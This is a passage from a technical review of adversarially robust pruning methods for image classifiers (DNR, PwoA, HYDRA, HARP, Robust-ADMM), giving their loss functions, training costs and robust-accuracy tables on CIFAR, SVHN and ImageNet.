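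Research on efficiency has continued to combine pruning with quantisation. Qu et al. (2025), in *Automatic Joint Structured Pruning and Quantization for Efficient Neural Network Training*, use a partially projected gradient method to limit the number of bits in each layer while pruning whole structures. They report matching or exceeding other joint methods on convolutional networks and transformers, but they compare ordinary performance, not resistance to attacks. *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examines robustness when pruning, weight clustering and quantisation are applied together for very small devices.

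Practical systems can still favour separate steps. *ARMOR* (2026) compresses radar-image classifiers to run on programmable chips. It prunes whole structures, fine-tunes the network with a few epochs of adversarial training, and then converts the weights and the signals between layers to 8-bit integers. It avoids adversarial training with quantisation in the loop because that adds complexity, and because quantising afterwards works with the existing tools for these chips. It tests each candidate network with 20-step PGD at 8/255 after quantisation, so the measured robust accuracy at least includes any damage from rounding.

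## DNR: ADMM inside a single training run

Robust-ADMM and prune-then-fine-tune both begin with a full round of adversarial training on a dense network. Dynamic network rewiring (DNR), described by Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues (2020) in *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs*, skips that round. It starts from random weights, removes most of them before the first batch, and trains the rest in a single run. The user chooses one sparsity for the whole network, and the method divides the surviving weights among the layers during training.

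### The loss, and what is left of ADMM

DNR trains on every image twice, once unmodified and once after a PGD attack:

J = β [ L(θ ⊙ m, x, y) + (ρ/2) Σₗ ‖θₗ ⊙ mₗ − zₗ‖² ] + (1 − β) L(θ ⊙ m, x′, y)

Here x′ is the attacked image and m is the mask, which holds a 1 for every surviving weight and a 0 for every removed one. ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and zₗ is a copy of layer l's surviving weights, saved at the start of the epoch. Kundu and colleagues set ρ to 0.0001 and β to 0.5, so clean and attacked images count equally.

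The squared term comes from ADMM's augmented Lagrangian, but little else of ADMM remains. The mask already enforces the sparsity limit, so the loss needs no indicator function. The loss also omits the dual variable, which Kundu and colleagues say stays at zero because they reset z to the current weights at the start of each epoch. The squared term therefore pulls each surviving weight towards its value at the start of the epoch. This pull is zero when each epoch begins and grows as the weight moves away from that value.

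This penalty depends only on how far a weight has moved, so it penalizes a weight of 0.02 and a weight of 2 equally if each moves by 0.01. Kundu and colleagues describe it as discouraging changes to large weights, but it treats large weights differently only because the mask tends to keep them and the penalty ignores removed weights.

### One epoch

DNR borrows its pruning and regrowth from a 2019 method for ordinary training called sparse learning. An epoch has five steps:

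1. For each batch, attack the images with PGD, compute J and update the weights using momentum, a running average of recent gradients. Removed weights go back to zero after each update, but their momentum keeps accumulating.
2. At the end of the epoch, remove a share p of the surviving weights in each layer, smallest first.
3. Give the layers the same total number of weights back, in proportion to the average momentum of each layer's surviving weights. This is the "normalised momentum".
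4. Within each layer, restore the removed weights with the largest momentum. They restart from zero.
5. Save the surviving weights as the new z and lower p.

The share p starts at 0.5 and falls linearly towards zero, so the mask changes quickly at first and then settles. Over the 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the shares add up to about 50, so at 95% sparsity DNR makes about 2.5 times as many replacements as the network has weights, although many must involve the same weights repeatedly.

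A removed weight stays at zero, so its momentum estimates the slope of the loss there. ADMM's dual variable settles at the same slope divided by ρ, so both methods can restore a weight when doing so would lower the loss. However, momentum reflects a much shorter history. With the usual coefficient of 0.9, about 90% of it comes from the last 22 batches, out of 391 in a CIFAR-10 epoch.

The restored weight then has a whole epoch to grow before the next pruning, whereas in ATMC a removed weight has to outgrow a kept one in a single gradient step.

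For channel pruning, DNR ranks each input channel of a layer by the sum of squares of the weights applied to it. It removes the lowest-ranked channels and restores the channels with the largest momentum, measured the same way.

### Moving weights between layers

Pruning every layer to the same sparsity can leave a small layer with almost no weights. The first layer of an image classifier might have 64 filters of size 3 × 3 over three colour channels, for a total of 1,728 weights. At 99% sparsity it keeps 17, so at least 47 of the filters are empty and pass on no information. A later layer with 512 filters of size 3 × 3 and 512 input channels still keeps about 23,600 weights at the same sparsity.

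DNR can correct such an imbalance quickly because it allocates restored weights by each layer's average momentum, not its size. Suppose a small layer keeps 100 of its 2,000 weights and a large one keeps 1,900 of 38,000. With p = 0.5, pruning removes 50 and 950. If the small layer's average momentum is three times the large layer's, the small layer receives 750 of the 1,000 restored weights and the large layer receives 250. The small layer then has 800 weights and the large one 1,200, so the total remains 2,000.

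Choosing pruning budgets by hand is harder for a robust network than for an ordinary one. Kundu and colleagues pruned one layer of VGG-16 at a time by 95% and measured the drop in accuracy on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. The two drops differed considerably in some layers, so pruning with budgets tuned on clean accuracy may remove weights that robustness depends on.

### Accuracy after one run

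The robust accuracies below are for seven-step PGD with an L-infinity bound of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01, the same attack DNR used in training. Kundu and colleagues describe the attack as starting from the unmodified image. Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs 64 pixels wide.

| Dataset and network | Pruning | Sparsity | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | unstructured | 95% | 86.74 | 43.21 |
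| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | channel | 50% | 85.83 | 42.36 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | unstructured | 95% | 87.32 | 47.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | channel | 50% | 87.49 | 48.33 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | none | 0% | 50.91 | 13.87 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | unstructured | 95% | 51.71 | 14.46 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | channel | 31% | 51.09 | 13.54 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, pruning 95% of the weights did not reduce accuracy, but the dense network was not very robust to begin with. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Kundu and colleagues plot accuracy against compression and report that accuracy is only negligibly lower than the dense network's up to about 95% unstructured sparsity. They give no exact accuracies at 99%, where differences between methods are likely to be larger.

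Channel pruning reached only about a tenth of that compression before accuracy suffered. It is still better for speed, because a channel can be skipped only when all its weights are gone, and unstructured pruning left at least one weight in 98.5% of the Tiny-ImageNet network's channels. For VGG-16 trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, Kundu and colleagues estimated a 6-fold speedup from channel pruning at 92% sparsity and a 1.3-fold speedup from unstructured pruning at 97%.

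These results also show that a sparse network can learn to resist attacks from random initial weights. Ye and colleagues had found that very narrow networks often failed to learn anything under adversarial training. DNR's networks keep their full width, and their masks can change. They also train on only clean images for the first five epochs, which may help them get past the stage where the narrow networks got stuck.

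### Comparison with Robust-ADMM

In *DNR*, the conference version of the paper, Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues compare their method with two versions of Robust-ADMM on CIFAR-10. One uses layer budgets tuned in advance, and the other prunes every layer except the first by the same proportion. They also include an earlier method that shrinks weights by penalizing their absolute values (an L1 penalty) and cannot fix the sparsity in advance.

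| Network | Method | Sparsity | Clean (%) | Robust, FGSM (%) | Robust, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Robust-ADMM, tuned budgets | 94.0% | 86.34 | 49.52 | 40.62 |
| VGG-16 | Robust-ADMM, uniform budget | 94.9% | 83.87 | 42.46 | 32.87 |
| VGG-16 | L1 penalty | 50.2% | 83.24 | 50.32 | 42.01 |
| VGG-16 | DNR | 95.2% | 86.74 | 52.92 | 43.21 |
| ResNet-18 | Robust-ADMM, tuned budgets | 93.2% | 87.15 | 54.65 | 46.57 |
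| ResNet-18 | Robust-ADMM, uniform budget | 94.9% | 86.10 | 50.49 | 42.24 |
| ResNet-18 | L1 penalty | 85.4% | 85.92 | 55.20 | 46.80 |
| ResNet-18 | DNR | 95.4% | 87.32 | 55.13 | 47.35 |

Under PGD at 8/255, DNR leads the tuned version by 2.6 points on VGG-16 and 0.8 on ResNet-18, with slightly fewer weights. It leads the uniform version by 10.3 and 5.1 points. The uniform version is closer to the original method, because Ye and colleagues used the same sparsity in every layer. The tuned version is a stronger baseline than the original. Most of DNR's advantage over the original method could therefore come from its layer budgets.

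The uniform baseline may also be weaker than it should be. When Piras and colleagues retrained Robust-ADMM with a uniform budget at 95% sparsity, VGG-16 had 38.44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, which is 5.6 points higher than in the table above, against a stronger attack. But its clean accuracy was 72.67%, compared with 83.87% for the DNR baseline. Training on clean as well as attacked images could explain the DNR baseline's higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, but Kundu and colleagues do not state whether their baselines used the mixed loss.

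The DNR paper does not compare DNR with prune-then-fine-tune, so it does not directly show whether the joint method keeps more robustness than pruning a robust network afterwards. Wang and colleagues used that simpler approach on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity and obtained about 47% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255. DNR's 47.35% is for a sparser network but a much weaker attack.

### Removing the ADMM-derived penalty

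Kundu and colleagues also ran DNR without the penalty on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255 was lower in all four cases:

| Network and pruning | Without penalty, clean / robust (%) | With penalty, clean / robust (%) | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, unstructured, 95% | 87.01 / 40.62 | 86.74 / 43.21 | +2.59 |
| VGG-16, channel, 50% | 86.28 / 41.25 | 85.83 / 42.36 | +1.11 |
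| ResNet-18, unstructured, 95% | 87.45 / 45.33 | 87.32 / 47.35 | +2.02 |
| ResNet-18, channel, 50% | 87.97 / 45.91 | 87.49 / 48.33 | +2.42 |

DNR outperforms tuned Robust-ADMM only with the penalty. Without it, DNR matches Robust-ADMM on VGG-16 and falls 1.2 points behind on ResNet-18.

The gains are surprisingly large for such a weak penalty. The penalty's gradient is βρ, or 0.00005, times the distance a weight has moved. At the starting learning rate of 0.1 with momentum of 0.9, a steady gradient moves a weight about as far as plain gradient descent would at a rate of 1. Over the 391 batches of an epoch, the penalty would shorten that movement by about 1%, and by less after the learning rate drops. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, is ten times as strong per unit of distance.

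Small changes can still alter the course of training, but there is no obvious reason for them to make the network more robust. The code may use a larger effective ρ than the paper gives, or the gains may be partly chance. Kundu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and a penalty with no effect would come out ahead in all four pairs one time in sixteen. Selecting each network at its best clean test accuracy adds more variation, since robust accuracy may be higher or lower at that point in training. Clean accuracy fell slightly in all four pairs, so the penalty may also have traded a little of it for robustness.

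### The cost of a single run

On CIFAR-10, DNR trains for 200 epochs. After the five clean epochs, every batch needs seven gradient computations for PGD and two for the weights, one on the clean images and one on the attacked ones. The whole run therefore takes about as much computation as 1,760 epochs of ordinary training.

The three-step Robust-ADMM baseline consists of dense training, 30 epochs of ADMM and retraining. Kundu and colleagues don't give running times or the lengths of the first and last steps. If dense training also takes 200 epochs, with eight gradient computations per batch, the first two steps take as much computation as 1,840 ordinary epochs. With 100 epochs of retraining, the total would be 2,640, or 1.5 times that of DNR. Searching for good layer budgets could mean repeating the last two steps.

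DNR's saving disappears if a robust dense network already exists. The training total for ADMM and 100 epochs of retraining would then be 1,040, compared with 1,760 for DNR. The saving also disappears when enough different sparsities are needed, because the three-step method can reuse one dense network while DNR has to start again for each. On these assumptions, the three-step method takes less training overall from the third target onwards. Prune-then-fine-tune takes even less, and a rule that sets layer budgets without extra training removes much of the need for a search.

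Sparsity does not reduce the computation in DNR's training proportionally either. Regrowth uses the momentum of every removed weight, so each update still computes gradients for the full network. Piras and colleagues write that single-run methods typically have a more demanding training step for similar reasons, but they consider these methods an efficient compromise overall.

### Missing tests against stronger attacks

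To check for gradient masking, Kundu and colleagues attacked the pruned ResNet-18 networks with more PGD steps and with larger bounds. Robust accuracy fell in both cases, as it should. FGSM, the single-step attack, was also weaker than PGD throughout. These results make it less likely that the attack failed badly, but they cannot rule out the weaknesses in PGD that AutoAttack targets. Since accuracy fell with more steps, the seven-step accuracies are also too high.

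Piras and colleagues found FGSM and PGD results for DNR but none for AutoAttack, and they did not retrain it for their benchmark. Kundu and colleagues released models and test code with the conference version, but a benchmark at other sparsities would also need training code, which may be why DNR was left out. Pavlitska and colleagues do not include DNR in their 2023 review, and no other group appears to have published a re-test.

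The main follow-up, by three members of the original group and two new colleagues, is *Toward Adversary-aware Non-iterative Model Pruning through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Fu and colleagues, 2022). It introduces DNR++, which adds Gaussian noise to the surviving weights to make the network more robust. If the noise stays on during testing, the gradient changes at random from one PGD step to the next, so a reliable attack would have to average gradients over many noise samples.

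Piras and colleagues re-tested FlyingBird, a close relative of DNR. It also prunes and regrows weights during one adversarial training run, but it uses gradient size to choose which weights to restore and has no ADMM-derived penalty. At 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 46.10% with ResNet-18 and 44.47% with VGG-16. The original PGD result for that ResNet-18 was 49.62%, about 3.5 points higher. A similar drop would leave DNR's ResNet-18 at about 44%, though the drop could be larger because DNR was tested with only seven attack steps. FlyingBird's results suggest that a single run can produce a robust network at this sparsity without ADMM.

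## PwoA: ADMM pruning without adversarial examples

Robust-ADMM, ATMC and DNR all generate adversarial examples throughout training, which takes up most of the computation. PwoA, introduced by Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, keeps ADMM and its hard limit on nonzero weights but trains only on unmodified images. The pruned network's robustness has to come from the original dense network, so PwoA's results help to show how much the adversarial loss contributes during pruning.

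Jian and colleagues designed PwoA for someone who wants to run a large, adversarially trained network on a small device. Another research group has already used a lot of compute to train the network and has published it. The user has the training images but not enough compute for more adversarial training.

Ordinary pruning destroys such a network's robustness. Jian and colleagues removed 75% of the weights of a robust CIFAR-10 network and trained the rest on clean images with the usual cross-entropy loss. Clean accuracy rose from 88.24% to 93.59%, but accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell from 52.61% to zero.

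### Matching the dense network's outputs

PwoA replaces the correct labels with the outputs of the dense network. This is knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The loss is:

L_D(θ) = τ² E [ KL( softmax(h(x)/τ), softmax(T(x)/τ) ) ]

Here T(x) and h(x) are the teacher's and student's output scores for a clean image x. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. The temperature τ flattens the probabilities so that small scores also affect the divergence.

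Jian and colleagues set the temperature τ to 30 and found that further tuning made no difference. At such a high temperature, the probabilities are nearly equal for all k classes, and the loss is approximately the squared distance between the teacher's and student's scores, after subtracting each set's mean, divided by 2k. This approximation does not depend on τ. In effect, the student has to reproduce all of the teacher's scores, including those for the wrong classes.

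The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so this loss is zero at first. It rises only when pruning changes the outputs.

### The HSIC term

The second part of the objective uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, including in non-linear ways. For a batch of n images, the estimate is:

HSIC(X, Z) = tr(K_X H K_Z H) / (n − 1)²

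K_X is a table of similarities between every pair of images in the batch, and K_Z is the same table for a layer's outputs. H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. The result is large when similar images produce similar outputs and different images produce different ones.

PwoA adds up two such terms over all layers, with Zₗ for the outputs of layer l and Y for the labels:

L_H(θ) = λx Σₗ HSIC(X, Zₗ) − λy Σₗ HSIC(Y, Zₗ)

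Minimising the first sum makes the layers depend less on the exact pixels. The second sum keeps them dependent on the label.

For a batch of two images whose similarity is a in pixels and b in a layer's outputs, with 1 meaning identical, HSIC(X, Z) is (1 − a)(1 − b). If the images share a label, HSIC(Y, Z) is zero, and the penalty falls as the layer makes their outputs more alike. If their labels differ, HSIC(Y, Z) is 1 − b. On CIFAR-10, λy is five times λx, so the label term always outweighs the pixel term for such a pair and pushes the outputs apart.

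The regulariser comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021) prove that HSIC(X, Z) limits how much a small perturbation can change a classifier's output. The proof assumes two classes and normally distributed inputs, and it limits only the average change over all images. The change on a single image can still be large enough for an attack to succeed, so the theorem is a reason to try the term but does not guarantee robust accuracy.

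### Inside the ADMM training step

The full problem is to minimise λL_D + L_H with at most a fixed number of nonzero weights in each layer. The projection and the dual update are those of Robust-ADMM, with the dual update correctly scaled. Only the loss in the training step changes:

θ ← θ − η ∇ [ λL_D(θ) + L_H(θ) + Σₗ (ρ/2)‖θₗ − zₗ + uₗ‖² ]

where η is the learning rate. Each update needs one gradient computation for the student and one pass through the teacher, instead of the 11 gradient computations that 10-step PGD requires.

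On CIFAR, ADMM runs for 50 epochs, followed by a hard prune and 100 epochs of fine-tuning with the same two losses. Jian and colleagues apparently project the weights every three epochs and multiply ρ by 1.35 each time, from 0.01 up to a limit of 1. ρ therefore reaches its limit after 16 multiplications, just before the hard prune.

This schedule affects which weights survive. Near a fixed point, a removed weight's score is the slope of the loss divided by ρ. In PwoA, the distillation part of that slope measures how much restoring the weight would improve the match with the teacher on clean images, but no part of the slope measures what the weight contributes under attack. Because ρ ends at 1, a thousand times its value in Robust-ADMM, the slope also has less effect on the score, and the final ranking is closer to a ranking by magnitude alone.

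### Robust accuracy up to 94% sparsity

Jian and colleagues tested PwoA on robust networks published by other researchers or trained by their own group. They pruned individual weights, with the same sparsity in every layer. The CIFAR networks are 34-layer wide ResNets (WRN-34-10) trained with LBGAT, a form of adversarial training in which an ordinary network guides the robust one. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR.

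| Dataset and network | Dense (%) | 75% sparsity | 87.5% sparsity | 93.75% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 98.66 / 91.57 | 98.66 / 90.00 | 98.66 / 87.37 | 98.59 / 77.21 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 88.24 / 52.61 | 88.51 / 49.03 | 88.66 / 46.09 | 88.51 / 43.33 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 60.66 / 28.93 | 60.92 / 26.44 | 61.44 / 24.20 | 62.53 / 21.43 |

At 75% sparsity, PwoA keeps between 91% and 98% of the dense network's robust accuracy. At 93.75% sparsity, it keeps 84% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100.

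Clean accuracy barely changes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it rises with sparsity while robust accuracy falls. Jian and colleagues attribute the rise to less overfitting. Another explanation is that the network is becoming more like an ordinary classifier, which is more accurate on clean images but less robust. Clean accuracy alone would not reveal this change.

PGD also reveals little of the robustness loss on MNIST. At 93.75% sparsity, the MNIST network has 94.43% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 77.21% under AutoAttack. The PGD step size was 0.01, so an attack that starts from the original image can change a pixel by at most 0.2 in 20 steps, short of the 0.3 bound.

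PwoA prunes without adversarial examples, but Jian and colleagues still used them to choose which checkpoint to report for each network, taking the one with the lowest average of clean and adversarial loss. They did not repeat runs with different random seeds, arguing that 150 epochs of random sampling make the results statistically significant. A long run doesn't show how much results would vary between runs, so differences of about a point remain uncertain.

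### Ablations: distillation does most of the work

Jian and colleagues pruned the same networks with each part of the objective switched on or off. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack, at 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% sparsity:

| Training loss | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Cross-entropy and HSIC | 47.49 / 40.71 / 13.04 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
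| Distillation | 89.28 / 86.48 / 76.00 | 48.26 / 44.87 / 42.01 | 25.52 / 23.34 / 20.11 |
| Distillation and HSIC (PwoA) | 90.00 / 87.37 / 77.21 | 49.03 / 46.09 / 43.33 | 26.44 / 24.20 / 21.43 |

Adding HSIC to distillation gains another 0.7 to 1.3 points. HSIC helps in all nine cases, so the gain is probably real. It may be slightly inflated, because Jian and colleagues report the best settings they found for each loss, and HSIC has two more settings to tune.

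HSIC cannot replace distillation on colour images. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 images, and adding HSIC raised its robust accuracy from 8.57% to 34.85% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. They called this gain without adversarial training modest. The zeros under AutoAttack come from a different network, but they suggest that a modest gain under PGD may not hold under a stronger attack.

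Adding the true labels back does great damage. On CIFAR-100 at 75% sparsity, Jian and colleagues added cross-entropy to the full PwoA objective, in which distillation has a weight of 1,000:

| Weight on cross-entropy | Clean (%) | Robust, AutoAttack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.92 | 26.44 |
| 0.01 | 61.74 | 25.31 |
| 0.1 | 65.03 | 22.52 |
| 1 | 78.66 | 0.08 |

Fine-tuning the pruned network on clean images and labels alone erases its robustness, even if it starts from a dense network's robust weights. To stay robust, the student has to keep imitating the teacher's outputs.

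### Why clean images are enough here

Training a student to match its teacher on clean images determines the student's scores on those images, but not how quickly the scores change when the images are slightly perturbed. Attackers exploit that change, so it is surprising that distillation preserves so much robustness.

In other settings, distillation on clean images often fails to preserve robustness. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained students on clean CIFAR-10 images to imitate robust teachers and tested them with 20-step PGD. A ResNet-18 student reached 40.13% robust accuracy, against 44.46% for its ResNet-18 teacher. A MobileNetV2 student reached only 5.46%, against 45.75% for its much larger wide ResNet teacher. On CIFAR-100, the student in a similar pair reached 1.30%, against 28.36% for its teacher. *How and When Adversarial Robustness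 Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) concludes that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness and proposes also matching input gradients.

PwoA's wide ResNet did far better on CIFAR-100, with 32.59% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 75% sparsity, compared with its teacher's 34.69%. The most likely reason is that PwoA's student starts out computing the teacher's function, on attacked images as well as clean ones, so distillation only has to preserve that function while ADMM removes weights. MobileNetV2 has a different design from its teacher and must learn the whole function from its values on clean images. As ADMM removes more weights, less of the original function remains, which would explain why robustness declines with sparsity.

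The two groups' teachers were also trained with different methods, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. One could test the starting point's effect by giving PwoA's student random initial weights.

### Training time

Jian and colleagues timed each method on one V100 GPU. Using only clean images, PwoA took 9.3 hours to prune the CIFAR-100 network to 75% sparsity, while Robust-ADMM took 2.6 hours. PwoA is therefore slower per epoch, and its advantage comes entirely from not needing attacks. Robust-ADMM finished with 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, as expected, because when trained without attacks it is ordinary pruning with cross-entropy.

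When PGD examples replaced 20% of the images, Robust-ADMM's training time rose to 12.1 hours. If training time grows in proportion, full adversarial training would take about 50 hours, or 5.4 times as long as PwoA. This fits Jian and colleagues' overall finding that Robust-ADMM and HYDRA needed four to seven times as much training time to match PwoA's robustness, though neither method matched it on CIFAR-100.

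Removing HSIC would probably make PwoA even faster, but it would lower robust accuracy by about one point. PwoA takes 6.7 hours longer than Robust-ADMM on clean images, and HSIC probably accounts for much of that difference, because running the teacher adds only a forward pass to each update.

None of these times include training the teacher. For a user who has no robust network, PwoA saves time only in the second stage.

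### How much of the robustness still needs attacks

Jian and colleagues also ran all three methods with 20% of the images replaced by PGD examples. The table compares robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and repeats PwoA's results on clean images.

| Dataset | Sparsity | Robust-ADMM, 20% attacked (%) | HYDRA, 20% attacked (%) | PwoA, 20% attacked (%) | PwoA, clean only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
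| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 43.31 | 48.09 | 51.07 | 49.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 43.20 | 48.09 | 50.07 | 46.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.75% | 42.61 | 47.74 | 48.44 | 43.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 14.95 | 22.81 | 27.31 | 26.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 12.73 | 22.36 | 26.46 | 24.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.75% | 8.40 | 21.95 | 25.28 | 21.43 |

The comparison puts the rival methods at a disadvantage. Robust-ADMM is designed to train only on attacked images, but here 80% of its training uses clean images with labels, and training on those destroyed robustness in the ablation. HYDRA used the loss of TRADES, another form of adversarial training, on a network trained with LBGAT, and Jian and colleagues found that this mismatch hurt its performance. They report that PwoA still performed best in most settings when every training image was attacked, but not for one wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

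The last two columns are more informative because they compare two versions of PwoA. On CIFAR-10, pruning with clean images alone lowers the dense network's robust accuracy by 3.6 points at 75% sparsity, 6.5 at 87.5% and 9.3 at 93.75%. Attacking a fifth of the images recovers 2.0, 4.0 and 5.1 points, respectively. On CIFAR-100, it recovers 0.9, 2.3 and 3.9. Pruning with clean images can thus preserve most of the dense network's robustness at moderate sparsity, but attacking images during pruning helps more as sparsity rises.

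These experiments do not show whether ADMM is needed, because Jian and colleagues did not test one-shot magnitude pruning followed by fine-tuning with the same distillation loss. They also did not compare PwoA with pruning followed by adversarial fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether PwoA outperforms that baseline.

### Where PwoA is likely to fail

HYDRA's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by only 0.4 points between 75% and 93.75% sparsity. PwoA's falls by 2.6 points when it prunes with some adversarial examples and by 5.7 points when it prunes with none. If these trends continued at higher sparsity, HYDRA would soon overtake even the version of PwoA that uses adversarial examples.

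The starting networks were also unusually large. WRN-34-10 has about 46 million parameters, so at 93.75% sparsity it keeps 2.9 million, roughly as many as ResNet-18 keeps at 75%. A ResNet-18 pruned to that sparsity had 49.61% robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255, down from 53.76% for the dense network. WRN-34-10 lost only 2.8 points under the same attack at the same sparsity. PwoA may therefore reach its limit at a lower sparsity on smaller networks, which have fewer weights to spare.

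Jian and colleagues did not test 95% or 99% sparsity, and they left the removal of whole filters to future work.

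## Later tests of Robust-ADMM at 90 to 99.9% sparsity

Ye and colleagues published Robust-ADMM before AutoAttack existed, and they did not clearly state the sparsity of their unstructured networks. Three later groups reran the method at stated sparsities, and two of them tested the pruned networks with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, Robust-ADMM keeps nearly all of the dense network's robust accuracy at 90% sparsity. It loses between a sixth and a quarter of that accuracy at 99%, and at 99.9% the network barely works.

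### HYDRA: an importance score for every weight

Sehwag and colleagues designed HYDRA to choose weights by their effect on the robust loss, without assuming that small weights matter least. It starts from an adversarially trained network, freezes the weights and gives each one a trainable score. Each training step has three parts:

1. In every layer, keep the weights with the largest scores, up to the sparsity limit, and set the rest to zero.
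2. Attack this sparse network with PGD and compute its loss.
3. Update all the scores, including those of the removed weights.

The mask either keeps a weight or removes it, so it has no useful gradient. HYDRA therefore treats the mask as if it varied continuously with the score. The gradient of a score is then the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, multiplied by the weight's frozen value. This product is a rough estimate of how much the loss depends on keeping the weight.

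HYDRA's scores start proportional to the weights, so it initially keeps the same weights as magnitude pruning. In one test at 99% sparsity, VGG-16 ended with 41.7% robust accuracy when the scores started this way and about 36.5% when they started random. After training the scores for 20 epochs, HYDRA fixes the mask and fine-tunes the remaining weights for another 100 epochs.

HYDRA measures the loss on a network that is already as sparse as the final one, whereas the ADMM stage of Robust-ADMM attacks a dense network.

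Sehwag and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, using the same VGG-16 design, adversarial training and dense starting network as Ye and colleagues. They attacked the networks using 50-step PGD at 8/255 with ten restarts. Both methods prune every layer by the same proportion.

| Sparsity | Robust-ADMM, clean / robust (%) | HYDRA, clean / robust (%) | HYDRA's lead in robust accuracy (points) |
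|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 79.4 / 44.2 | 79.4 / 44.2 | – |
| 90% | 76.3 / 44.4 | 76.6 / 45.1 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 72.9 / 43.6 | 74.0 / 44.7 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 55.2 / 34.1 | 59.9 / 37.9 | 3.8 |

At 90% sparsity, Robust-ADMM lost no robust accuracy, and HYDRA's lead was small enough to be due to chance. At 99%, robust accuracy was 10.1 points below the dense network's with Robust-ADMM and 6.3 points below with HYDRA. Clean accuracy fell much more, by 24 points with Robust-ADMM.

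Too little training does not explain the difference. Robust-ADMM used 100 epochs for pruning, five times as many as HYDRA, and 300 epochs in total, compared with HYDRA's 220. HYDRA also gets large gains from as few as five epochs of score training.

Sehwag and colleagues repeated the comparison at 99% sparsity on six other networks. On five of them, Robust-ADMM reached 30.9% to 42.2% robust accuracy, and HYDRA was 2.9 to 6.3 points higher. On MobileNetV2, which is already compact before pruning, Robust-ADMM failed to train and stayed at 10%, while HYDRA reached 26.4%.

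### HARP and the collapse at 99.9%

HYDRA and Robust-ADMM normally give every layer the same sparsity. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2023) introduced HARP, which learns importance scores and layer budgets together. Each layer has a trainable number that sets the share of its weights to keep. While the whole network exceeds its target size, a penalty proportional to the excess pushes these shares down. The penalty starts weak and grows in steps, so training prioritizes robustness first and size later. No layer may keep less than a tenth of the target share.

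Robust-ADMM and HYDRA were retrained for comparison. The table gives the results for networks trained with standard adversarial training or, for ImageNet, a variant that needs less computation. AutoAttack's perturbations are limited to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN accuracies are averages over the ten digits, because some digits are much more common than others.

| Dataset and network | Sparsity | Dense, AutoAttack (%) | Robust-ADMM, clean (%) | Robust-ADMM, AutoAttack (%) | HYDRA, AutoAttack (%) | HARP, AutoAttack (%) |
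|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99% | 45.30 | 71.42 | 37.64 | 40.89 | 45.58 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 45.30 | 26.39 | 18.80 | 23.97 | 34.32 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99% | 42.12 | 62.28 | 32.21 | 36.15 | 42.48 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99.9% | 42.12 | 21.28 | 16.29 | 19.74 | 32.16 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 99% | 43.56 | 84.34 | 35.47 | 42.40 | 42.07 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 43.56 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 16.49 | 34.31 |
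| SVHN, VGG-16 | 99% | 43.59 | 76.33 | 27.39 | 36.24 | 42.36 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 99.9% | 43.59 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 11.99 | 32.47 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 90% | 28.79 | 35.26 | 11.01 | 19.88 | 22.57 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99% | 28.79 | 11.41 | 3.69 | 10.09 | 11.24 |

On CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, HARP matches the dense network while Robust-ADMM falls 7.7 points short on ResNet-18 and 9.9 on VGG-16. These gaps are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was under a point for Robust-ADMM. At 99.9%, Robust-ADMM is at chance level on SVHN and not far above it on CIFAR-10.

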